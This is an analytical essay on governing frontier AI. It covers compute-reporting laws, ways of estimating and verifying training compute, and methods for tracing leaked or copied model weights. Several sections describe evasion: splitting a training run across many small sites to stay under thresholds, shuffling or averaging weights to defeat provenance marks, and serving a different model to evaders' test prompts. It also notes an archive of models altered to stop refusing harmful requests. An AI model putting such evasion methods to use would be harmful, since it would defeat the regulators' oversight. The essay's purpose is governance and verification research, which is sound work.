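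The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. The details listed in the guidelines do not include the data centres' addresses. A developer can argue that its model should not count because it is not among the most advanced, but must supply evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

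These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

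California's SB-53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the developer must publish a report on its website before making a new model available to others, and certain developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. The public report therefore appears only when the model is finished.

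New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold. Large developers, which the law now defines by revenue, must file a statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the contents as the company's identity, contact details and, for some companies, ownership. Companies renew the statement every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. One statement can cover many runs, so filing it is more like registering a farm than a calf. The regulator may add reporting duties, so it could later ask about individual runs.

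Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, regardless of the model's training compute.

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered large computing clusters, so it combined a register of runs with something like a register of holdings. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order showed that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested how accurate it would be if a company tried to cheat. The Chip Security Act and the export rule of November 2026 deal with chips and their customers,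 so neither would replace the reporting rule.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the developer files | When | Does compute at several sites count together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute estimate and method | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to | Yes |
| California | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Public report on the model; large developers also send risk assessments | Report before others can use the model; assessments of internal use regularly | Yes |
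| New York, from 2027 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, by a large developer | Company's identity and owners | Before development, deployment or operation; renewed every two years | Yes |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Algorithm filing and security assessment | Around the launch | Compute is irrelevant |
| US federal order, revoked | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or a large cluster | Details of the run or cluster | During development | Yes for a run, no for a cluster |

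The "yes" answers follow from how the laws define a model. The Commission tells developers to count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, so they cannot justify omitting a site. The two states also apply their thresholds to the model and make no exception for work done at several sites.

The EU's duties depend on the developer putting the model on the European market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own research would have little to report there. The same gap let English dairy farmers leave out male calves they never meant to sell. Those calves were nearly worthless, but a model that a company keeps to itself may be the one a regulator most needs to know about. California partly closes the gap by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these summaries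 don't record each training run.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful with time. According to Ansari, the compute used for the largest runs has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold increase in about 20 months. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of routine notifications, but training methods are also becoming more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a developer can match this year's 10²⁵ FLOP model next year with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and will not have to notify anyone.

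### How to count the operations

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute. One starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the most operations that each chip could perform per second, and *U* the share of that maximum it actually achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so *U* is well below 100%. For 10,000 chips with a maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% for 90 days, the total is:

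10,000 × 7.8 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a common type of language model, *C* is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each weight needs two operations to process a token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight, which gives the 6. A model with 300 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data also needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

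Regulators could ask for both the number of chips and the size of the model. These figures come from different records, so a developer who understated one would also have to falsify the other. If the figures disagreed, regulators would have a specific discrepancy to ask about.

Honest estimates can still differ. The Commission allows an error of 30%, so a developer who reports 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used slightly more than 10²⁵. Developers must also work out what to include. If they use a model to write 100 private training examples and keep the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments, safety tests and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers do not count. A developer close to the threshold could try to relabel some of its work to fit one of these exclusions.

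### One run at four sites

If the developer divides the 10,000 chips equally among four data centres, each site performs about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, although the whole run is about three times the threshold. The law requires the developer to add the four sites' computation together, but an inspector who visited only one site, or a cloud company that owned only one, would see a run too small to report.

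A dishonest developer would make one training run at four sites look like four separate runs, which is the reverse of how Britain's linked holdings were abused, where a dealer could make several distant farms look like one. A register can deal with this by giving each run one number and requiring every data centre to quote it. That would work for developers who declare their runs. But a developer who wants to hide a run will tell each site something different, and somebody will be able to link the four records only by comparing all the customers' identities and dates.

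Developers also have legitimate reasons to split a run across sites. One local grid may not be able to supply enough electricity for the largest runs, and researchers at Epoch AI have described how a company could link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of optical cable. The registry entry for a run must therefore be able to list several locations, and splitting a run is not by itself evidence of cheating.

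### Could a developer use thousands of small sites?

In ordinary training, the chips share their proposed changes to the weights after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. DiLoCo, a newer family of methods, needs far less communication:

1. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. It trains its copy alone for a number of steps.
3. It sends the other sites a compressed summary of how its weights have changed.
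4. The sites average these changes, update their copies and start again.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could hide a large training run by distributing it across separate sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have proposed a treaty that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. In the paper's scenario, the developer keeps every site below the registration threshold, connects the sites through ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet lines, and trains for up to two years.

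Rahman built a simulator to estimate the cost. It starts with the operations the chips perform and subtracts the losses from distributing the training. Copies of the model diverge while they train separately, compression makes the changes they share less accurate, and averaging many copies works less well than training one. Rahman took the sizes of these losses from published experiments.

The simulator also accounts for the limited memory at each site. A small site cannot hold a large model, so a cheating developer has to train a smaller one on much more data than is ideal. The last column of the table shows how much compute a conventional developer would need to train an equally good model.

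| Compute after distribution losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Conventional run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that a developer could break the proposed treaty for under $2 million, the EU's rules for $31 million and California's for $3.8 billion. The treaty result is the most worrying, because two small sites would be very hard to detect.

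The other two figures are less relevant to current law than they seem. The EU and California have no register of clusters, so a developer could hide a run from them without using tiny sites, by renting one ordinary data centre and not sending the notification. The tiny sites would also use compute inefficiently. By the simulator's estimate, the 34 sites would produce a model that an honest developer could have trained with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Rahman thinks this measure of quality is too harsh when a model has been trained on only moderately too much data, because developers often prefer small models that are cheap to run.

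Rahman derived the two-year limit for a world in which a treaty has slowed progress in AI. At the present pace, by the same formula, any run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Finishing 10²⁵ FLOP in that time takes as much equipment as finishing 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and by Rahman's figures that equipment would cost between $441 million and $2.3 billion. Shorter runs could still pass the thresholds, as Rahman says, but they would be far more expensive and conspicuous.

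The estimates are also extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Most of the experiments behind the simulator used 16 or fewer copies of a model, but its largest scenarios have thousands of sites. Covenant-72B did somewhat better than the simulator's assumptions, which is some evidence that the method will continue to scale. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain.

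#### What would stop it?

Rahman rated six countermeasures against private groups and against governments. The ratings are judgements, and the simulator did not test most of them.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Yes |
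| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |

A chip registry is strong because distributed training wastes compute, so a cheat needs more chips than an honest developer and has to keep all of them off the register. But the 34-site run uses only 544 chips, about a thousandth of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. A registry could miss 544 chips and still look nearly complete. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would need about 75,000, which is much harder to overlook. Older chips without location checks would remain a gap, especially since newer methods can combine different kinds of chip in one run.

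Whistleblowers should also be most useful against the biggest operations. An operation with thousands of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it, whereas a handful of trusted staff could look after 34 sites. Rahman suggests copying the American financial regulator's scheme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty.

The proposed memory limit would close a loophole that Rahman found in the treaty. Fifty older Nvidia A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a much larger model without exceeding the speed limit. Capping memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. The run would still be possible, but the violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality.

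Slow connections would hinder the cheat even more, raising the cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. Rahman still rejects limits on internet speed, because they would have to apply to millions of households and a determined cheat could get a faster line. Monitoring traffic fails because the sites don't need to send more data than many homes do, and encryption hides the content.

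### How could anyone check a declared run?

All the reporting laws in force start from figures that developers supply. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain, where developers cooperate voluntarily, had no independent technical means to verify those figures. A developer could understate a run's compute or leave the run out, and these errors need different checks.

#### Usage logs

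The easiest evidence to obtain is the billing records a cloud company already keeps. They include the type and number of chips, how long the customer used them, and how much power and network capacity they needed. A chip like those in the example performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A log showing 21.6 million chip-hours would contradict a developer's claim to have stayed below the threshold.

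Some researchers have suggested that cloud companies should warn regulators when a customer passes a set fraction of a compute threshold. In the four-site example, each company would record 5.4 million chip-hours, or 78% of the EU's threshold, so a warning at 50% would catch all four. If the developer used 20 companies, each would record only 16%. Regulators would also have no logs for a developer that owns its chips, unless the developer had to hand over its own records.

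A log proves that somebody used the chips, but not whether they were used to train AI, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests with cooperative users, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Even without disguise, false alarms would be a problem. If one job in a hundred were a training run, and the software correctly classified about 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, only about one in six of the jobs it flagged would be training runs.

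#### Counters inside the chip

A chip could count its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against cheating because software can access them. Secure counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to become common enough. Even a reliable counter would give only a total and could not separate the operations that trained a model from those that served customers.

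#### Training transcripts

A training transcript is a record detailed enough for somebody else to repeat parts of the run. In outline, it works like this:

1. At regular intervals during the run, the chips save a snapshot of the weights, and the developer records which data came next.
2. The chips send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each snapshot. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights, but the developer can't change the snapshot later without changing the fingerprint.
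3. After the run, an inspector picks some intervals at random.
4. The developer supplies the snapshot, data and code for each one, and a trusted computer repeats that part of the training.
5. The inspector compares the result with the next snapshot.

The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. As with random audits of chips, checking 29 intervals at random would very probably expose a run in which a tenth of the intervals were false. If the run has 1,000 intervals, that is 2.9% of the work, although for the example run it would still occupy all 10,000 chips for two and a half days.

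A match is strong evidence that the declared data and code produced the weights, which is much more than a birth certificate can prove about a calf. The match can't be exact, however, because chips working in parallel add numbers in slightly different orders and the rounding errors accumulate. The inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a clever cheat might hide something within that tolerance. Ansari classifies the method as still needing research and development.

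It also exposes nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret. Each snapshot is a usable or partly trained copy of the model, and the data and code may be just as valuable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and admit that this is "a tall order". This should be easier when a government checks a company under its own laws than when China and the United States check each other.

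#### Looking for the run that nobody declared

Even a perfect transcript of one training run can't show whether there were others. To rule those out, Scher and Thiergart recommend "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what all its chips were doing and shows that they had too little time left for a hidden run. Like the auditors' estimate of England's missing male calves, this method compares what should be there with what people have reported.

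Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and inspectors can verify the use of 15 million. The other 6.6 million would be enough for about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. The inspectors could reasonably conclude that the data centre had not hidden an entire reportable run.

| Evidence | What it can prove | Readiness | What it reveals |
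|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How many chip-hours a customer used | Cloud companies already keep them | The size and timing of projects |
| Recognition software | That the work looked like training | Tested only with cooperative users | Patterns of activity |
| Secure counters | How many operations a chip performed | Several years away | Total activity |
| Training transcript | That the declared data and code produced the weights | Needs research | Weights, data and code |
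| Compute accounting | That too little time was left for a hidden run | Depends on the other methods | What every chip was doing |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found that four include some form of cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work. Four of the proposals go further and would require an authority's approval before a large run could begin, much as farmers needed a licence for each journey during the foot-and-mouth outbreak. Approval would give inspectors time to set up a way to record a transcript, but a developer who wanted to hide a run would not apply.

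Until the technical methods are ready, inspectors could do some of the same work in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. But inspectors would have to combine their results. If four data centres each had 6.6 million unexplained chip-hours, each could pass its own inspection even though together they had enough for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

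## Can copies of model weights be traced?

The livestock precedent is weakest for copies of model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never learn that a thief has a copy.

### Checks that depend on counting

Most livestock checks work because the number of animals on a farm changes only through births, deaths and movements. If a farm had 100 cattle, then bought 20 and sold 30, with no births or deaths, an inspector should count 90. Any other total means a record is wrong or an animal is missing. Most of these checks don't work for model weights, because files can be copied.

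| Livestock check | Why it works for cattle | What happens with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match the seller's report with the buyer's | An animal cannot be on both farms | The sender keeps the original |
| Count the herd | A theft or unreported sale leaves too few animals | A theft leaves every file in place |
| Look for one number on two farms | It must be a mistake or a fraud | Exact copies always share a digital fingerprint |
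| Compare a farm's sales with what it could have raised | A ranch cannot sell more cattle than it bought or bred | One file can supply any number of people |
| Close the record at slaughter | That animal is gone | Other copies may remain |
| Ask whether the holder is authorised | It does not depend on counting | It still works, once somebody has found the copy |

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about 27 minutes. If everyone with a copy sent it to one new person every 27 minutes, there would be 1,024 copies after four and a half hours. A thief could cut the transfer time to less than seven minutes by first rounding each weight to half a byte, which usually makes the model only slightly worse.

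A registry of digital fingerprints could identify exact copies of a model's weights file. But changing a single weight slightly gives the file a completely different fingerprint while the model behaves as before, and rounding changes nearly every weight. The registry would therefore catch only people who passed on the file unaltered.

Deletion is just as hard to check. A carcass proves that a particular cow is dead. A company that has to delete a model can wipe its drives in front of an inspector, but this shows only that those drives are empty. There may be a backup in another building or a copy on a former employee's laptop. This is a problem for honest companies too, since they can't prove that they kept no copies.

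### Are weights more like a disease?

Model weights can be copied, so they resemble a pathogen more than an animal. They do nothing while stored on a drive and need chips to run, much as a virus needs a host, so the chips correspond to the herd. Fine-tuned versions are like new strains.

The livestock comparison explains why it makes sense to register chips even if the real worry is the models. Officials register animals, which are large and countable, and then check them for infection instead of trying to count bacteria. Ansari gives similar reasons for regulating computing power instead of trained models: large training runs use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computing operations are easy to quantify.

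It also explains why early action matters so much. That action may have to come within the first hour of a leak, compared with the first week of an outbreak.

The comparison with livestock is misleading partly because an infected cow usually carries something a test can find, such as the bacterium or antibodies against it, while a chip that ran a stolen model yesterday and a weather forecast today keeps no trace of the model.

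Weights can also be stored for years without being loaded onto a chip, and the nearest livestock equivalent is frozen bull semen. New Zealand has come close to eradicating *Mycoplasma bovis* by finding and culling infected herds, but clearing every suspect chip would not eradicate a model, because anyone with the file on a drive could load it again.

The biggest difference from tracing livestock disease is that someone who steals weights will try to keep them, whereas farmers do not want diseased cattle, even if some hide them to avoid the consequences. Disease also spreads by contact, without anyone deciding to spread it, but a file spreads because a person sends it. Investigators of a leak should therefore look for people who had access and a motive, rather than treat every chip in the same building as exposed.

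### Hidden marks and inherited traits

DNA tests can expose a false cattle tag, and an investigator who finds a suspicious model needs a similar way to check its origin. Methods for doing this look either for hidden marks that a developer added on purpose, like a brand on a cow's hide, or for traits that the model acquired in training anyway, like the cow's DNA. The distinction is clear, although researchers use the words "watermark" and "fingerprint" inconsistently for these methods.

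A common mark is a secret trigger. The developer trains the model to give a particular answer to a meaningless question, then puts that question to any model it suspects is a copy. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can add a mark to a model that is already public. It instead proposes searching for odd prompts that make the original model prefer certain words, then checking whether the suspect model has the same preferences.

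A developer could put a different mark in each authorised copy of a model to identify whose copy leaked. A parentage test can show only which model leaked, because all the copies have the same inherited traits. Such marks would be the closest thing to an ear tag for weights. However, two dishonest holders might defeat them by comparing their files to find the marks, or by averaging the files to blur both marks.

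A mark is useful only if it survives the changes people normally make to models. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four: further training, storing the weights less precisely, pruning (removing parts of the model) and merging with another model. *EverTracer* (2025) tested its mark after pruning 5% or 20% of a model, depending on the pruning method, because heavier pruning damaged the model itself. The paper also found that its mark survived merging better than rival marks. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports merging marked models with others in proportions from 10% to 90%.

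These are sensible tests of accidental damage, but they are less informative about a thief who knows about the mark and looks for it. Similarly, a farmer with pliers may be able to remove a tag that would stay on when the animal uses a feeder.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The most reliable parentage tests need the weights of both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) bases such a test on the order of the many small units in each layer of a model. This order has no effect on the output. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up doing which job, and fine-tuning alters the units without reordering them. A model and its descendants therefore share an order that an unrelated model would match only by chance.

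The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other.
2. See whether the paired units are in the same positions.
3. Calculate how often two unrelated models would agree this well by chance.

If a layer had only ten units, two unrelated models would agree in every position about once in 3.6 million comparisons. Real layers have far more units, so a chance match is even less likely.

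Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the descendants had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train its parent. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2-70B, though this does not reveal who leaked it.

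Someone who copies a model can defeat the simple version by shuffling the units after training, which doesn't change the model's answers. The researchers therefore designed a second version that compares two sets of signals inside each layer. Anyone who shuffles one set has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model will probably stop working properly. If both sets give the same pairing of units between the two models, the models are almost certainly related.

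The second version separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked when the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones. It can also compare models with different designs. But nobody has proved how often it will give a false alarm, whereas the simple version has an exact error rate. Nobody can list all the ways a cheat might rearrange a model without changing its answers, either.

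### Testing a model by asking it questions

A thief can offer a stolen model as an online service without releasing the weights, so investigators may have only the model's answers to examine. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspect model and its supposed parent the same random prompts and counted how often both produced the same next word. They then checked whether the suspect matched its supposed parent more often than it matched several unrelated models.

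In trials on more than 600 small models, a test for whether one model descends from another identified 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the models it identified were in fact descendants. The test's developers warn that it is less reliable on heavily modified models.

However, models can give similar answers even if neither was derived from the other. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that two models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent model and its real descendant. Similarly, two cows of the same breed can look more alike than a mother and her calf.

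One way to trace a copied model is to look for mistakes it shares with the original. Historians work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from by looking for errors that appear in both, since correct text could have come from anywhere. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to multiple-choice questions. They choose questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do, then give them to the suspected copy with the options in different orders.

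In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its parent to 39 of 40 such questions, compared with 10 for an unrelated model. Random questions separated the two models less well, with 32 and 21 matching answers. Across 770 pairs of models, the method found 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. In a second trial, which varied how the models were set up for users, it found 93.5% of related pairs.

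Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use the order of a model's training data. A model memorizes examples from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones, and its descendants inherit this pattern. An unrelated model should not show the pattern if the developer shuffled the data, as most do. The researchers tested over 40 fine-tuned models. For all but six, the chance of seeing such a strong pattern in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less.

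This method needs the developer's training data in its original order, which a training transcript would preserve. It can work even if the only evidence is text, such as a suspected bot's posts. In that case it needs several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if the developer repeats the last part of the training run several times with the data reshuffled. If that part is 1% of the run, each repeat would take most of a day on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example.

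| Test | What investigators need from the suspect | What else they need | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, simple version | Weights | Parent's weights | Found all 69 related pairs, even after 750 billion tokens of further training; fails if someone shuffles the units |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | Answers from the parent and unrelated models | Found 80–90% of descendants; weaker after heavy changes |
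| Zhang and colleagues | Answers | Parent's internal scores for each option | Found 87.8% with 1% false alarms |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Probability of each word, or enough answers to estimate it | Training data in order | Very strong evidence for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models |

Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against a company trying to evade detection. Such a company could watch for likely test questions and answer them with a different model.

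Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high for searching a whole market. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 online models secretly come from a stolen one. The test by Zhang and colleagues would flag about 88 of them and 999 unrelated models, so only about one in twelve flagged models would be a real descendant. Question-based tests are therefore best used like New Zealand's bulk milk tests, to decide where to look more closely. A regulator could then demand the weights and run a stronger test before accusing anyone.

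### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

Accusations that a model was copied can be hard to settle. In July 2025, for example, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its public Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely certain weights vary in each layer of a model. They then compared these layer-by-layer profiles between models, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.927 on average, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The profiles also stayed almost the same in several known cases where a developer had trained an existing model further or converted it to a new design.

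Huawei's research lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the accusers' analysis had disappeared from GitHub, where they had posted it, though an archived copy survived. The accusers' second piece of evidence was a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported.

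The evidence justifies suspicion but falls well short of proof. Nobody had measured how often the profile method gives a false match, and pairs of models within Alibaba's own Qwen family scored as high as 0.9. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but not necessarily the weights. Both models are public, so an independent laboratory could run the more robust test by Zhu and colleagues, which would provide much better evidence than either side has offered.

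The case also shows the value of a birth record. A registry entry made when Huawei started training, with a few snapshots from early in the run, could have cleared or implicated the company without statistical analysis.

### Distillation leaves no copy to find

A developer that can't obtain a rival's weights can still copy much of what the rival's model does by distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers without transferring any weight files. Distillation has no real equivalent in livestock, because an animal can't acquire another's traits, such as milk yield, by observing it.

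Parentage tests on the weights will not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues deliberately count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the two started from different random numbers. A question-based test might detect a resemblance, but that could also arise because both models learned from similar data.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly avoided regional restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries called "transfer stations", and saved money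 by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to its own "technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) wrote in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory gave no evidence.

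The American agencies also describe distillation as a legitimate research technique, so the two governments agree more than their language suggests. The agencies object that the companies allegedly got access by breaching the American developers' terms of use. In their quoted replies, the Chinese ministries do not address the transfer stations.

The advisory names the models each company used, but outsiders would need the developers' account records to check it. At least one detail looks wrong. The agencies place DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its targets, and Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. The discrepancy is a reason to ask for the records, though it does not disprove the main accusation.

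A registry of weights could not help here, because the evidence is in the teacher model's customer logs. The agencies recommend that American developers look for accounts with far more use than their subscriptions would suggest. They also recommend that developers compare findings with other developers and cloud companies, since a customer who spreads the work across many accounts may look ordinary in each one.

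### Registering custodians instead of copies

Since nobody can count copies of model weights, a government could register the people and places allowed to hold them. Governments already treat dangerous pathogens this way. American laboratories that keep certain pathogens must register, submit their staff for vetting and keep an inventory of stored samples, without counting the individual bacteria.

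Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar approach for monitoring every running copy of a model. Strong security would keep the weights inside a data centre that inspectors would watch closely. The register would then need to list only a few sites and custodians (the companies and staff permitted to hold the weights).

| What to register | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised custodians | That a company or person found with the weights had no right to them | Copies that nobody has found |
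| Approved sites | Weights stored or running in the wrong place, if inspectors look there | A hidden drive |
| Access logs | Who opened or exported the file, and when | A thief who can alter the log or get round it |
| Encryption keys tied to particular chips | An unapproved chip asking for the key | Weights copied after a chip has decrypted them |

An access log is the nearest equivalent of a movement record. It is much more useful if the custodian sends each entry straight to someone else, because a dishonest administrator can quietly edit a log that exists in only one place. The state keeps its own record of a cow, in addition to the farmer's, for the same reason.

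Encryption could go further and make a stolen file useless. It might work like this:

1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A chip that needs to run the model proves its identity and shows which software it is running.
3. A key server checks that the chip is on the register and at an approved site, then sends it the key in a form that only that chip can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, where the data centre's own staff cannot read them.

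The key server would also produce a reliable list of every chip that had sent a request to run the model. Some of Nvidia's chips already have protected memory of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-funded government. They also propose using the technology to show that the weights a company runs for its customers are the ones that evaluators tested. That would prevent the AI equivalent of a tag swap, in which a company sends a safe model for testing and then sells a different one.

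Limiting the speed of a data centre's outgoing connection is another defence, because the weights file is so large. A data centre that only answers questions sends users text, which takes up little space, so it does not need a fast connection. At 10 megabits per second it could still send roughly 300,000 tokens every second, but the 2-terabyte file would take over 18 days to leave instead of 27 minutes. Rounding the weights would cut this to between four and five days, still long enough for somebody to notice. A speed limit would do little against distillation, because a billion tokens of answers take up only about 4 gigabytes.

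A thief could carry model weights out of a site on a drive. If the rules allowed weights to leave only on numbered, encrypted drives, inspectors could count those drives as they count cattle and notice if one was missing. They would still have to search people for unofficial drives.

The number of custodians matters as much as the security at each one. If each has an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten custodians and 63% with a hundred. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved, but within about two weeks somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. With a list of approved researchers, investigators would have known where to start asking, but by then it was too late to get the weights back.

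### Weights that anyone can download

Many developers publish their weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China in particular has embraced this practice, and that researchers say it is narrowing the gap with the United States. A custody register makes no sense for these models, because everyone is authorised to hold a copy.

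Developers can't recall copies either. If a publisher deletes a model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, anyone who downloaded it still has it. Some people now organise to keep such copies available. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers links to open models that supposedly nobody can ever take down. That claim is a little too strong, because a torrent link works only while somebody is sharing the file.

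A members' archive called LibreAGI addresses that weakness by rewarding people for sharing. Members earn four times the normal credit for a model of which only one copy remains, according to *LibreAGI* (2026). At the end of November 2026 its public catalogue listed 33 models, including 23 versions altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. All 33 matched the digital fingerprints of the originals on Hugging Face. An exact match shows that a copy is genuine, but it doesn't show that the model is safe.

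A registry could still record each public release's publisher, date, digital fingerprint and parent models. Officials could then warn companies that use known descendants of a flawed model. Publishers would have to supply the parentage, and honest mistakes would be common. For example, LibreAGI's catalogue gives the wrong licence for four models, although the original pages state that the parent model's licence applies. Parentage tests are unusually practical here because the weights of both models are public.

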